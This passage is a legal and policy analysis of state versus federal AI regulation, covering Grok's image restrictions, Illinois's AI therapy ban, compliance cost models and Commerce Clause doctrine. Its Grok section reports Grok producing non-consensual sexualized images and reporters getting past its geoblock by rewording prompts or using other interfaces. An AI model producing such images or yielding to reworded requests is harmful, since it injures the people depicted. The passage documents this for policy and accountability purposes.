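Several people involved in federal policy make a similar distinction. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, the White House's March 2026 framework calls AI development an "interstate phenomenon" but would leave states their traditional powers over child protection and fraud. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), wants a national standard for developing models that still lets states and parents protect children. a16z's *The Commerce Clause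 in the Age of AI* argues that states should regulate harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. a16z invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in limiting state demands on them.

These positions make the most sense for harms to the user. California can protect a child in Fresno by regulating the chatbot she uses there, without affecting anyone in Ohio. The positions are harder to apply to cyberattacks. If someone in Nevada uses a released model to attack a water system in Fresno, a rule that covers only users in California doesn't protect the victims. Extending the rule to the user in Nevada might protect them, but Frazier opposes that kind of reach across state borders.

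Having Congress regulate model development and states regulate use doesn't fully solve this either. DLA Piper reads the Obernolte-Trahan draft as displacing state laws on what developers do before deployment, but not state laws on what happens afterwards. The Nevadan is misusing a model after deployment. On that reading, Congress would take over much of the regulation of training and testing but leave room for 50 different rules about a filter whose failure could hurt people in any state.

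Even if Frazier is right about what California may require, his argument doesn't restrict developers. A developer that already runs a cyber filter in California can turn it on in other states without anyone's permission.

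## When firms split a product and when they change it everywhere

Companies consider commercial as well as legal reasons when deciding how far to extend a safeguard. In January 2026, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI restricted one image feature of the Grok chatbot for all users and another only where the resulting images were illegal.

### Grok's two restrictions

xAI had opened Grok's image tools to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Users of X, the social network connected to Grok, soon began asking it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days to January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, as Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok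 to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reported.

X first limited the image features to paying subscribers. TechSpot (2026) found that this only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to the Grok account. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app.

The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into xAI on January 14. X published new restrictions the same day. The Grok account would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. X also said it would geoblock users from generating images of real people in such clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in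 Grok*).

The geoblock covered the Grok account and Grok inside X. The statement didn't extend it to Grok's separate app and website, or list the places where it applied. California may not have been one of them, because a picture of someone in a bikini isn't necessarily the "sexually explicit material" that the state's deepfake law covers.

### Whether the geoblock worked

The best evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where TechSpot confirmed that the geoblock applied. Grok answered some requests there with a message that it couldn't generate that kind of image. But reporters from The Verge, a technology news site, could still use X's apps and websites to undress real women in photos, often by rewording the request. They used free accounts, so the subscriber limit didn't stop them either.

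The Associated Press tested a free account based in California the day after the announcement, and Grok produced images of people in bikinis. Kurtenbach (2026) also reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that free users could still edit images through a button on X and in the separate app and website. The California result doesn't prove that a block failed, since X never said it had one in the state.

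Reuters ran a larger test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January, but with samples this small, chance could explain the drop. The published figures combine the two countries, so they don't show whether the British reporters got more refusals.

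The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. Their developers could apparently prevent this kind of image by applying one refusal rule to everybody, without knowing where each user was.

Grok produced far fewer sexualized images in public posts after the changes. A group of attorneys general also wrote that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*). But X had introduced the subscriber limit, the editing restriction and the geoblock within a week, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the geoblock. No public test has directly compared blocked and unblocked places.

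### Rules that protect the person in the picture

California Attorney General Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. He told the company to stop creating sexually explicit images of minors or people who hadn't consented, and to stop helping others create or publish them (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He gave it five days to confirm the steps it was taking.

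The published demands don't mention where the user or the person depicted is. Blocking these requests only in California would have been a risky way to comply, because users elsewhere could still have made explicit images of Californians.

AB 621, a California law that had taken effect two weeks earlier, lets public prosecutors sue companies that recklessly aid and abet the distribution of such images. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person depicted suffered actual harm. Websites that refuse to comply within 30 days face penalties of $25,000 per violation, The Markup reported. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported on November 23 that there had been no update on California's investigation since January.

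The Amsterdam District Court went further on March 26, ordering xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands who have not explicitly consented. The order carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026).

xAI had told the court that its safeguards were adequate. But Offlimits, the Dutch organisation against online abuse that brought the case, had managed to make a sexualized video of a real person from one photo on March 9. The companies had written to Offlimits that same day rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still do this. xAI also argued that it couldn't stop all abuse and that the court shouldn't penalise it for what malicious users did, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing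 images* (2026). The court replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it has to prevent the unlawful images.

This part of the order depends on where the person in the picture lives. Offlimits argues that xAI therefore can't offer the undressing function anywhere, because Grok doesn't check where victims live. That is the winning side's interpretation, and Golunova's summary describes the ban only as protecting Dutch residents. But it is hard to see how xAI could comply more narrowly. A photo of a woman on a beach doesn't show whether she lives in Utrecht or Antwerp, and neither does the user's network address. xAI could ask for proof of consent for every photo, but that would also be a worldwide change.

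Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were misleading because people could still make the images through the separate app and website. SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. A company that announces a safeguard in general terms but applies it only in some places risks a similar claim.

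A geoblock may also have to cover more places over time. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote on December 3 that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect that week. With the ban in force, a company that blocks nudified images only where they are illegal has to block them in all 27 EU countries. Vergnolle argues that Europe might do better to enforce the rules it already had, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, assessed Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under that act in January and has not announced a decision.

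### One app left Illinois and another changed its wording

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The law forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it (Rinehart, 2025, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*). The maximum fine is $10,000.

Slingshot AI marketed its app Ash as the first AI designed for therapy. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* reported that people in Illinois could no longer set up a profile. In a message to them, the company said that the state was still working out its policy and "we've decided not to operate in Illinois." By September, the company was using the message to urge them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" (Newsday, 2025).

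Earkick kept offering its chatbot in Illinois, but changed the description on its website from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The firm had first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users put it in their reviews, so that people searching for a therapist would find the app. Earkick may have lost some new customers in every state by dropping the word again, but it didn't have to find out who was in Illinois.

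Changing the wording doesn't settle whether Earkick complies, because the statute covers providing therapy as well as advertising it. The law defines therapy to include services that "improve" someone's mental health, and a self-care bot presumably aims to do that. Earkick's co-founder Karin Andrea Stephan called parts of the law "very muddy". The company paper *New Laws, Same Mission* (Stephan and Bay, 2025) maintains that Earkick can comply because it offers support that doesn't mimic therapy. Szoke, of Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, also finds the law unclear on points such as whether it allows general education about mental health.

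In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, Gerke doubted that a $10,000 fine would deter companies, but noted that some apps had already left Illinois. A small firm may leave even when the fine is modest, because hiring lawyers and redesigning the product can cost more than the state's users bring in.

There seems to be no public report that Ash has returned to Illinois. According to Aguilar (2026), its maker also withdrew it from the United Kingdom in January 2026, citing concerns about the rules there. Aguilar also says that British regulators leave companies little room to avoid medical device rules by calling an app a wellness product, so Earkick's approach might not work as well there.

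Leaving one state is easier than leaving many. Lopopolo (2026) reported in July that at least six states had acted against chatbots that offer something close to mental health care. By September, Tobey and colleagues had counted at least eight state laws specifically about mental health chatbots, in Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. An app that withdrew from all eight states would lose far more users than Ash lost in Illinois.

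Companies also delay launches. According to *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026), OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in the United States in January 2026 but held it back from the UK and EU until it had dealt with additional compliance requirements. The product gives advice based on a user's medical records. Delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a product, because the company doesn't have to take anything away from existing users.

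No major companion chatbot company appears to have announced a notice, time limit or age check that it applies only in California or New York. Some may apply one without saying so, since a company has little reason to advertise that users elsewhere get less protection.

The best-known changes, such as OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT, have applied well beyond California. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, also made a broad change, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Newsom had signed California's SB 243 about two weeks earlier, but the company also faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers and questions from regulators, so the law was at most one reason among several. The lawsuits came from families in several states, so protecting only Californian teenagers would have done little to prevent more of them.

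### The split-or-unify calculation

A simple comparison explains much of this behaviour. Let *N* be the number of users outside the state, *v* the average yearly value the company loses for each of them if it applies the state's rule to them, and *C* the yearly cost of running a separate configuration. Splitting the product is cheaper when

*N* × *v* > *C*

Suppose a chatbot has 88 million American users outside California, and a separate configuration costs $10 million a year. These figures are invented.

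| Average loss per outside user | Cost of applying the rule everywhere | Cost of a separate configuration | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $44 million | $10 million | Split |
| $0.05 | $4.4 million | $10 million | Unify |

The break-even point is $10 million ÷ 88 million users, or about 11 cents per user. The average loss can exceed that even when a rule bothers few people. If one in 100 users outside California cancels because of a time limit, and each cancellation loses $50 a year, the average loss is 50 cents. If only one in 1,000 cancels, it is 5 cents.

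A company would therefore apply a crisis referral everywhere, since almost nobody will leave because a suicidal user sees a hotline number. The referral may also save the company money by preventing lawsuits, which would make *v* negative. A company would confine a rule like a one-hour limit on adults to California. A ban on romantic role-play that applies only to children falls between the two, because most of the company's paying customers are adults.

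*C* includes engineers' time, testing, and handling location errors. Some of these costs are hard to estimate, so cautious companies probably use one version everywhere more often than the simple calculation would predict.

A company can also leave the state, which makes financial sense if its users there are worth less than the cheaper of the other two options would cost. Suppose an app has 1 million American users, each worth $5 a year. A separate configuration for one state costs $300,000, and applying a strict rule nationally would cost about $900,000. About 4 percent of Americans live in Illinois, so if Illinois adopted the rule, the app's users there would be worth about $200,000 and leaving would be cheapest. If California adopted the same rule, the app's 120,000 users there would be worth $600,000 and splitting would be cheapest.

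Ash's and Earkick's decisions fit this pattern, although neither company has published the figures behind its decision. Ash had built its marketing around therapy, so dropping that claim nationally would have been expensive, and Illinois had only a small share of its potential customers. Earkick could drop the word at little cost.

The calculation includes only the company's money. Suppose a safeguard costs the company $0.50 per user outside California but spares those users an average of $0.45 each a year in harm that the company never pays for. The net loss is then $0.05 per user, or $4.4 million in total, so applying the safeguard everywhere would be better overall. The company would still split the product because its own loss would be $44 million. Lawsuits from injured users outside California can narrow this gap by making the company pay for some of the harm.

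### When one market's rule spreads

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explains in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) why companies often follow EU rules around the world. A jurisdiction's rule spreads in this way when five conditions hold:

- its market is large;
- its regulators are able to enforce the rule;
- it chooses strict standards;
- the rule covers something that can't easily move away, such as consumers;
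- companies can't, or don't want to, divide their product between markets.

California meets the first four conditions well. Its market is too big for most consumer companies to abandon, its Attorney General is active, its chatbot rules are strict, and companies can't move its teenage users to another state. Whether its rules spread therefore depends on the last condition, that the product is hard to divide. A California-only configuration divides the product, so each improvement in location checks or in controls outside the weights makes it less likely that companies will voluntarily apply California's rules elsewhere.

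Bradford's fifth condition can hold for legal, technical or economic reasons, and the Grok cases involved more than one. The Dutch order is hard to divide legally because it protects people whom xAI can't identify from its users. The reason not to divide a crisis protocol is mainly economic, since a company could confine it to California but would save little. SB 53's framework can't easily be divided because it covers the developer's models.

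Companies have responded to privacy laws in different ways. California's law, which took effect in 2020, requires covered companies to let residents opt out of the sale of their personal information. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to all its US customers. Other companies showed the opt-out link only to visitors who seemed to be in California, which was easy because software for managing privacy notices could already vary them by location. When the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* blocked readers in Europe.

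Mobile apps offer more systematic evidence. Kumar, Virkud and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-Scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps*, tried to download 5,684 popular apps from Google's store in 26 countries. Of these, 3,672 (65 percent) were unavailable in at least one country. Developers' decisions accounted for more of this than government takedowns did. Some developers also released different versions in different countries, including some with weaker security settings or privacy disclosures.

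That study predates the current chatbot laws and compares countries rather than states, so it is weak evidence of how often companies will split products by state. Splitting by country is also easier, because app stores sort users by country but not by state. Still, many developers will clearly split a product when the tools are cheap.

### Twelve laws with different demands

Splitting gets more expensive as more states pass their own rules. Tobey and colleagues compare companion chatbot laws from California, New York, Hawaii, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. About 30 percent of Americans live in those states. Their comparison appeared shortly before Newsom signed Adam's Law, so it doesn't include that law's stricter rules for California.

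| Subject | Common approach | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Which bots the law covers | Most laws cover bots with human-like features that sustain a relationship | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation; Hawaii has no exception for business bots |
| AI disclosure | All twelve require it | Some require a notice at the start, while others require repeated notices |
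| Children | Ten laws add protections for minors | New York's and Rhode Island's don't |
| Finding out users' ages | Most duties start once the provider knows that it is dealing with a child, or has grounds to think so | Colorado and Georgia require reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexual content |
| Suicide and self-harm | All twelve require detection and referral | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for repeated or severe signs |
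| Professional claims | Several laws stop bots from posing as mental health professionals | Colorado's also covers other professions, including dietitians and attorneys |

Where all twelve laws agree, a company has little reason to split its product. It has to build an AI notice and a crisis protocol anyway, and hardly any users in the other 38 states would leave because of those features. A shared rule also reduces *N*. If 30 million of the chatbot's 100 million users live in states with the same rule, the loss from unifying applies to 70 million people rather than 88 million, and the break-even point rises from 11 to 14 cents.

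The crisis rules differ mainly in how much a company has to do. Oregon requires it to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how the chatbot should respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing a hotline number. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. A company could work with clinicians to design one protocol that meets both requirements, then use it in every state. This would probably be cheaper than also maintaining a weaker version for Nebraska, and it would protect more people.

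Differences in coverage are harder to handle this way. A chatbot that answers questions about cooking might not sustain a relationship with anyone, so it might fall outside most of the laws. But it still simulates human conversation, so unless an exception applied, its operator could have duties in Iowa that it didn't have in Washington. A company has to work out which of its products each law covers before it can compare the settings.

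Applying the strictest rules everywhere doesn't produce one obvious product either. Hawaii's law is the broadest on business bots, California will have the strictest time limits, and Connecticut's test for minors depends partly on what a bot is foreseeably capable of doing. A company that combined all of these would give people in Idaho a product that no state required. In Connecticut, it might decide to exclude minors because even with its best filters, the bot would still be capable of something the law lists.

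Companies would likely use one crisis protocol and one set of AI notices nationally, apply similar protections to most children, and keep separate settings for unusual rules such as California's time limits. They would also have to track legal changes. On August 11, for example, Colorado's Attorney General proposed rules that could affect how the state enforces its law.

### Arguments over the patchwork

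In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025), Vaile Wright, who oversees health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, favored a federal approach, arguing that uniform and more specific rules could lead to better outcomes. Wright still expected the patchwork of state laws to continue. Several federal bills now propose uniform rules.

Small firms have the strongest complaint about cost, because much of the work is the same however many users they have. A configuration that costs $10 million comes to 10 cents per user for a company with 100 million users. A simpler one that costs $300,000 comes to 30 cents per user for an app with 1 million. If a dozen states each require a separate configuration, the small app pays $3.60 per user, most of the $5 each user is worth. Its only realistic choices are then to use one configuration everywhere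 or withdraw from the more demanding states. Large companies can afford separate configurations, so a patchwork of state rules may leave them with less competition.

Fragmentation also leaves people with unequal protection, even where nobody has argued for the difference. A woman in Nevada has the same interest as a woman in California in not having a stranger digitally undress her in a photograph. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that AI needs international rules. That seems right for this kind of harm, since a national rule would still leave victims exposed to users abroad.

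The case for state differences is stronger when people disagree about what is good for the user. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that regulates professions, told the Associated Press that the state's ban was meant to ensure that only licensed therapists do therapy. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through an affiliation with the National Association of Social Workers, rejected the idea that a shortage of therapists justifies giving a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the Illinois law partly protectionist because the governor also presented it as a way to protect jobs. He prefers Utah's approach, which allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and meet rules on advertising and privacy.

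A single national rule would have meant choosing between these positions in 2025, when there was little evidence for either. With separate state laws, researchers can in principle compare what happens to people in Illinois and Utah. But a ban can prevent people from collecting the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth, led the first known randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. After eight weeks, its users had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who didn't use it, though human staff monitored every interaction. Jacobson objected that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that their apps were safe and effective.

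Researchers would also have to measure what people in Illinois used instead of Ash. Gerke noted that patients could still use general chatbots like ChatGPT for conversations that resemble therapy. If many of Ash's potential users did so, its withdrawal might have left less "AI therapy" on sale in the state without reducing how much people relied on AI for mental health advice. A useful study would follow similar groups of people in both states and record their symptoms, their visits to human therapists and their use of all chatbots, not just the apps the laws named.

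## Constitutional limits and federal preemption

Federal law can limit California's AI rules in two ways. The Constitution stops a state from burdening trade between states too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Congress can also preempt state law by passing a statute that displaces it. It had not done this for AI safety by early December 2026, so for now most of the argument is about the Constitution. In both cases, it matters whether a company can comply with a California rule for Californians alone.

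### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm memo, divides it into three principles. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, control business wholly outside its borders, or impose burdens on interstate trade that far outweigh the local benefits. California's AI safety laws don't openly favour local companies, so challengers would probably rely on the other two principles.

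The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona required growers to pack and label Arizona cantaloupes in an approved way, even those to be sold in other states. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because Arizona had only a slight interest in it and the burden was substantial. Challengers rarely win under the *Pike* test, in which a judge upholds an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

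The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in tight confinement, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The producers said that compliance would raise the cost of each pig by 9.2 percent and cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. The Court upheld the law, ruling that a state law isn't void merely because it has practical effects in other states, since many ordinary state laws have such effects in a national market.

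The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Justice Gorsuch wrote that farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Arnold & Porter's memo treats this passage as the opinion of the Court, but only four of the nine justices supported it. Justice Barrett, the fifth vote for California, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden but that judges couldn't weigh it against a moral benefit. The four dissenters would have let the *Pike* claim continue. So California can't assume a law is safe from a *Pike* challenge just because companies can sell a separate version there.

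*Ross* also left open how far a state may directly regulate conduct elsewhere. Courts still strike down some laws of this kind. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, struck down a state law's royalty requirement for art resold in other states. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected Minnesota's attempt to control the prices that drug manufacturers charged wholesalers outside the state.

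The law is unclear for cases that fall between those and *Ross*. Arnold & Porter imagine a North Dakota law that, for safety reasons, regulates how companies develop AI anywhere. Such a law might survive if AI built elsewhere had serious effects in North Dakota, but probably not if the only connection to the state was a few of the developer's employees. The Court also suggested that other parts of the Constitution might limit a state's reach, so a challenger who lost under the Commerce Clause could still have an argument.

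### Why location checks matter in court

In early internet cases, courts assumed that websites couldn't tell where their visitors were. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law against sending minors indecent material online, partly because someone who posted it had no reliable way to keep New Yorkers from seeing it. Complying with the law would therefore have meant changing what people saw everywhere.

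Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes challenged that reasoning in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001). They argued that companies were already developing tools to identify users' locations, and that a state rule could be reasonable even if those tools were imperfect. In their view, a court should compare the actual cost of sorting users with the local harm the rule prevents. In 2023, Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued that location checks, by then an ordinary part of online business, made many state internet rules easier to defend.

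The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014). The agency sued under California disability law to make CNN caption its online videos. The court rejected CNN's Commerce Clause defence, in part because CNN could offer captions to visitors in California and leave its site unchanged for everyone else. Captions, like a chatbot's break reminders, are a feature setting.

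In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a California shopper sue a Canadian payment company in California, partly because the company allegedly knew his phone was there. The case concerned where a plaintiff can sue, not the Commerce Clause, but it gives companies a reason to be careful with location data. A company that runs a California-only configuration has to estimate who is in the state, so it would struggle to argue later that it didn't know it was dealing with Californians.

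Arnold & Porter concludes that a *Pike* claim is "relatively unlikely to succeed" if a company can separate its markets, for example by geofencing (applying rules within a geographic boundary). The firm reached this conclusion in a memo for the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group for technology start-ups. The conclusion is more persuasive because it doesn't help the client, which has an interest in limiting state regulation.

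The conclusion depends on location checks working reasonably well. If a company can identify only 80 percent of its Californian users, it may have to apply the rule to many people in Nevada and Oregon to avoid missing the rest. Those people would bear a burden California didn't intend. A challenger could use measured error rates to show that separating users by state is less practical than it sounds. The state could reply that people wrongly included can share their device location.

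Who pays for a separate configuration also matters. In the earlier invented example, the configuration costs $10 million a year, and the company has 12 million users in California and 88 million elsewhere in the country. If the company charges only Californians, each pays about 83 cents. If it spreads the cost across everyone, each user pays 10 cents, and users outside California pay $8.8 million of the $10 million. In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch stressed that nobody had plausibly shown that out-of-state consumers would have to pay. A company that chose to spread the cost would have a weak complaint, since it could have charged only Californians.

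The objection is much stronger if compliance requires changing the shared weights, because users in Ohio then get California's version unless the company maintains two models.

### The case against state AI laws

a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, published its constitutional argument in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53. It criticised New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. It argued that a developer couldn't comply with such laws by publishing a safety statement about one state, because the required disclosures concern the whole model. It also said that companies with free products have no price to raise, so they can't pass on their costs as pork producers can.

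Open-source developers can't control where people use their models. a16z warned that a developer in Washington State might be unable to release a model at all because of something another company could do with it in New York.

a16z is right that a document about a model is hard to split by state, and that nobody can geoblock a model after releasing its weights. But two of its criticisms of the RAISE Act, as the act stood before the 2026 amendments, are hard to reconcile. It said that the act contained nothing to strengthen protection against unsafe AI, but it also objected that the act required safeguards and could stop a dangerous release.

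a16z's evidence on small firms is also weaker than it looks. It cites a study in which Europe's privacy law reduced small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. That law applies across the whole EU, so the study suggests that compliance costs hurt small firms even under a single uniform rule. It doesn't show that differences between states cause the harm.

In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), Frazier made a broader argument to a House subcommittee that month that national security and economic stability make frontier models a matter for the federal government alone, and that Congress's failure to act doesn't give states permission to step in. He distinguished AI from pork because "a pig is a pig", while a model trained for one state's rules would differ from one trained for another's, and laboratories can't afford 50 training runs.

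That is a good argument against a law that dictates training, but not against one that requires a filter or a timer. Frazier himself told the subcommittee that states should protect people "at the point of use". His view of congressional silence also goes further than the case law. Under *Ross*, a state may generally regulate its own market, even on a subject of national importance, until Congress displaces the rule or a court finds the burden excessive.

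State lawmakers defend their laws mainly on practical grounds. In June 2026, 104 Democratic, 98 Republican and one independent state legislator wrote to Congress to oppose preemption in a draft federal AI bill. They warned that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, worried that a federal framework could severely weaken his state's consumer protections. These arguments for Congress to leave states alone don't answer the constitutional objection, but they bear on the local benefits that a judge would weigh under *Pike*.

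### Applying the arguments to SB 53

SB 53 and the chatbot laws look very different when compared with Justice Gorsuch's three choices.

| Choice | SB 53 | SB 243 and Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | Yes, and one framework can cover every user | Yes, but people in other states would also get California's limits |
| Keep a separate California version | No, for nearly every duty | Yes for notices, settings and most filters; only partly for assessments and audits |
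| Leave California | This doesn't end the duties | This ends them if the company can keep Californians out |

Arnold & Porter thinks the best candidates for a *Pike* challenge include laws that a company can't avoid by leaving the state or separating its products. A company can't avoid SB 53 either way. A Texas developer with no California customers could also argue that California was regulating conduct that takes place entirely in Texas, such as how the company tests models and who may use them inside its offices.

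California could point out that SB 53 doesn't prescribe how a developer trains its model, so Frazier's argument about 50 training runs doesn't apply. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a16z's concern about small start-ups mostly doesn't apply either. Several large developers were already publishing similar frameworks before the law, which reduces the burden it adds but also makes its added benefit harder to prove.

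California can also point to harm within its borders, since a cyberattack or biological weapon launched from anywhere could kill Californians. If significant local effects can justify regulating conduct elsewhere, catastrophic risk is one of the better examples. Because the attacker could be outside the state, filters that apply only to California's users do least against these harms, and California has its best argument for rules that reach beyond those users.

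A judge would probably be more sympathetic to a challenge from the Texas developer than from one in San Francisco, which makes its decisions in California. Under current law, SB 53 should usually survive a *Pike* challenge because its burden is modest, but it is doubtful whether the state can apply it to a company with no real connection to California.

A developer might have a better chance with a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment restricts laws that force people to speak. a16z cites Ninth Circuit rulings that found similar problems with disclosure laws for social media companies. Showing the disclosures only to Californians wouldn't resolve this objection, because the state would still be forcing the company to publish its views on a risk.

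### Applying them to the chatbot laws

SB 243 and Adam's Law are easier to defend under the Commerce Clause. Their duties apply when a company offers a chatbot to someone in California, and protecting a child there is plainly a local benefit. The company can turn on the crisis protocol or the time limit for that child without changing the chatbot for an adult in Ohio. If the company uses a single national version because it is cheaper, the burden on Ohio results from the company's choice.

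The open-source objection is also much weaker here because both laws place their duties on operators. A developer who publishes weights but doesn't offer a companion chatbot normally has no duties under either law.

An operator could still object to some duties, particularly if an audit or an inadequate filter forced it to retrain the shared model. It could argue that a rule written for California applied nationwide in practice. The strength of that argument would depend largely on evidence of whether California-only filters work.

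The Constitution may also help settle whether the duties that refer only to "users" protect people in other states. Applying them to users in Ohio, for example, would turn a local rule into a direct regulation of business outside California. Courts generally prefer a reasonable interpretation that avoids a serious constitutional problem, so the Commerce Clause is another reason to limit the duties to users in California.

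### What the federal government has done

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national AI policy and opposed what it described as burdensome state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify states with laws it considered onerous and restrict those states' access to some broadband funding. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules but leave child safety laws in place.

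An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state statute. When the Justice Department brings or joins a suit, it has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state rule. It can use the same Commerce Clause arguments as a private company, but those arguments are weaker when a company can comply in California without changing its model elsewhere.

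Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discusses it alongside a draft bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The framework would leave child protection and fraud to the states. It only makes recommendations to Congress, so a company can't rely on it as a defence against California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

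In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI. Trump's order had asked the agency to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful answers. That theory has little to do with a one-hour limit or a crisis referral. A notice that a chatbot is artificial makes deception less likely, and a chatbot that tells a child it loves her isn't giving a truthful answer. A policy statement also doesn't bind a court as a statute does.

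The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have barred state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", according to the Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he concluded that it would do more harm than good, because of its sweeping preemption, unless Congress changed it.

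Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. It would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of that month, Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI's wider dangers before the midterm elections, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

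### Where the FRONTIER Act would draw the line

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

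Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. As set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these are:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports to government about AI safety and security incidents.

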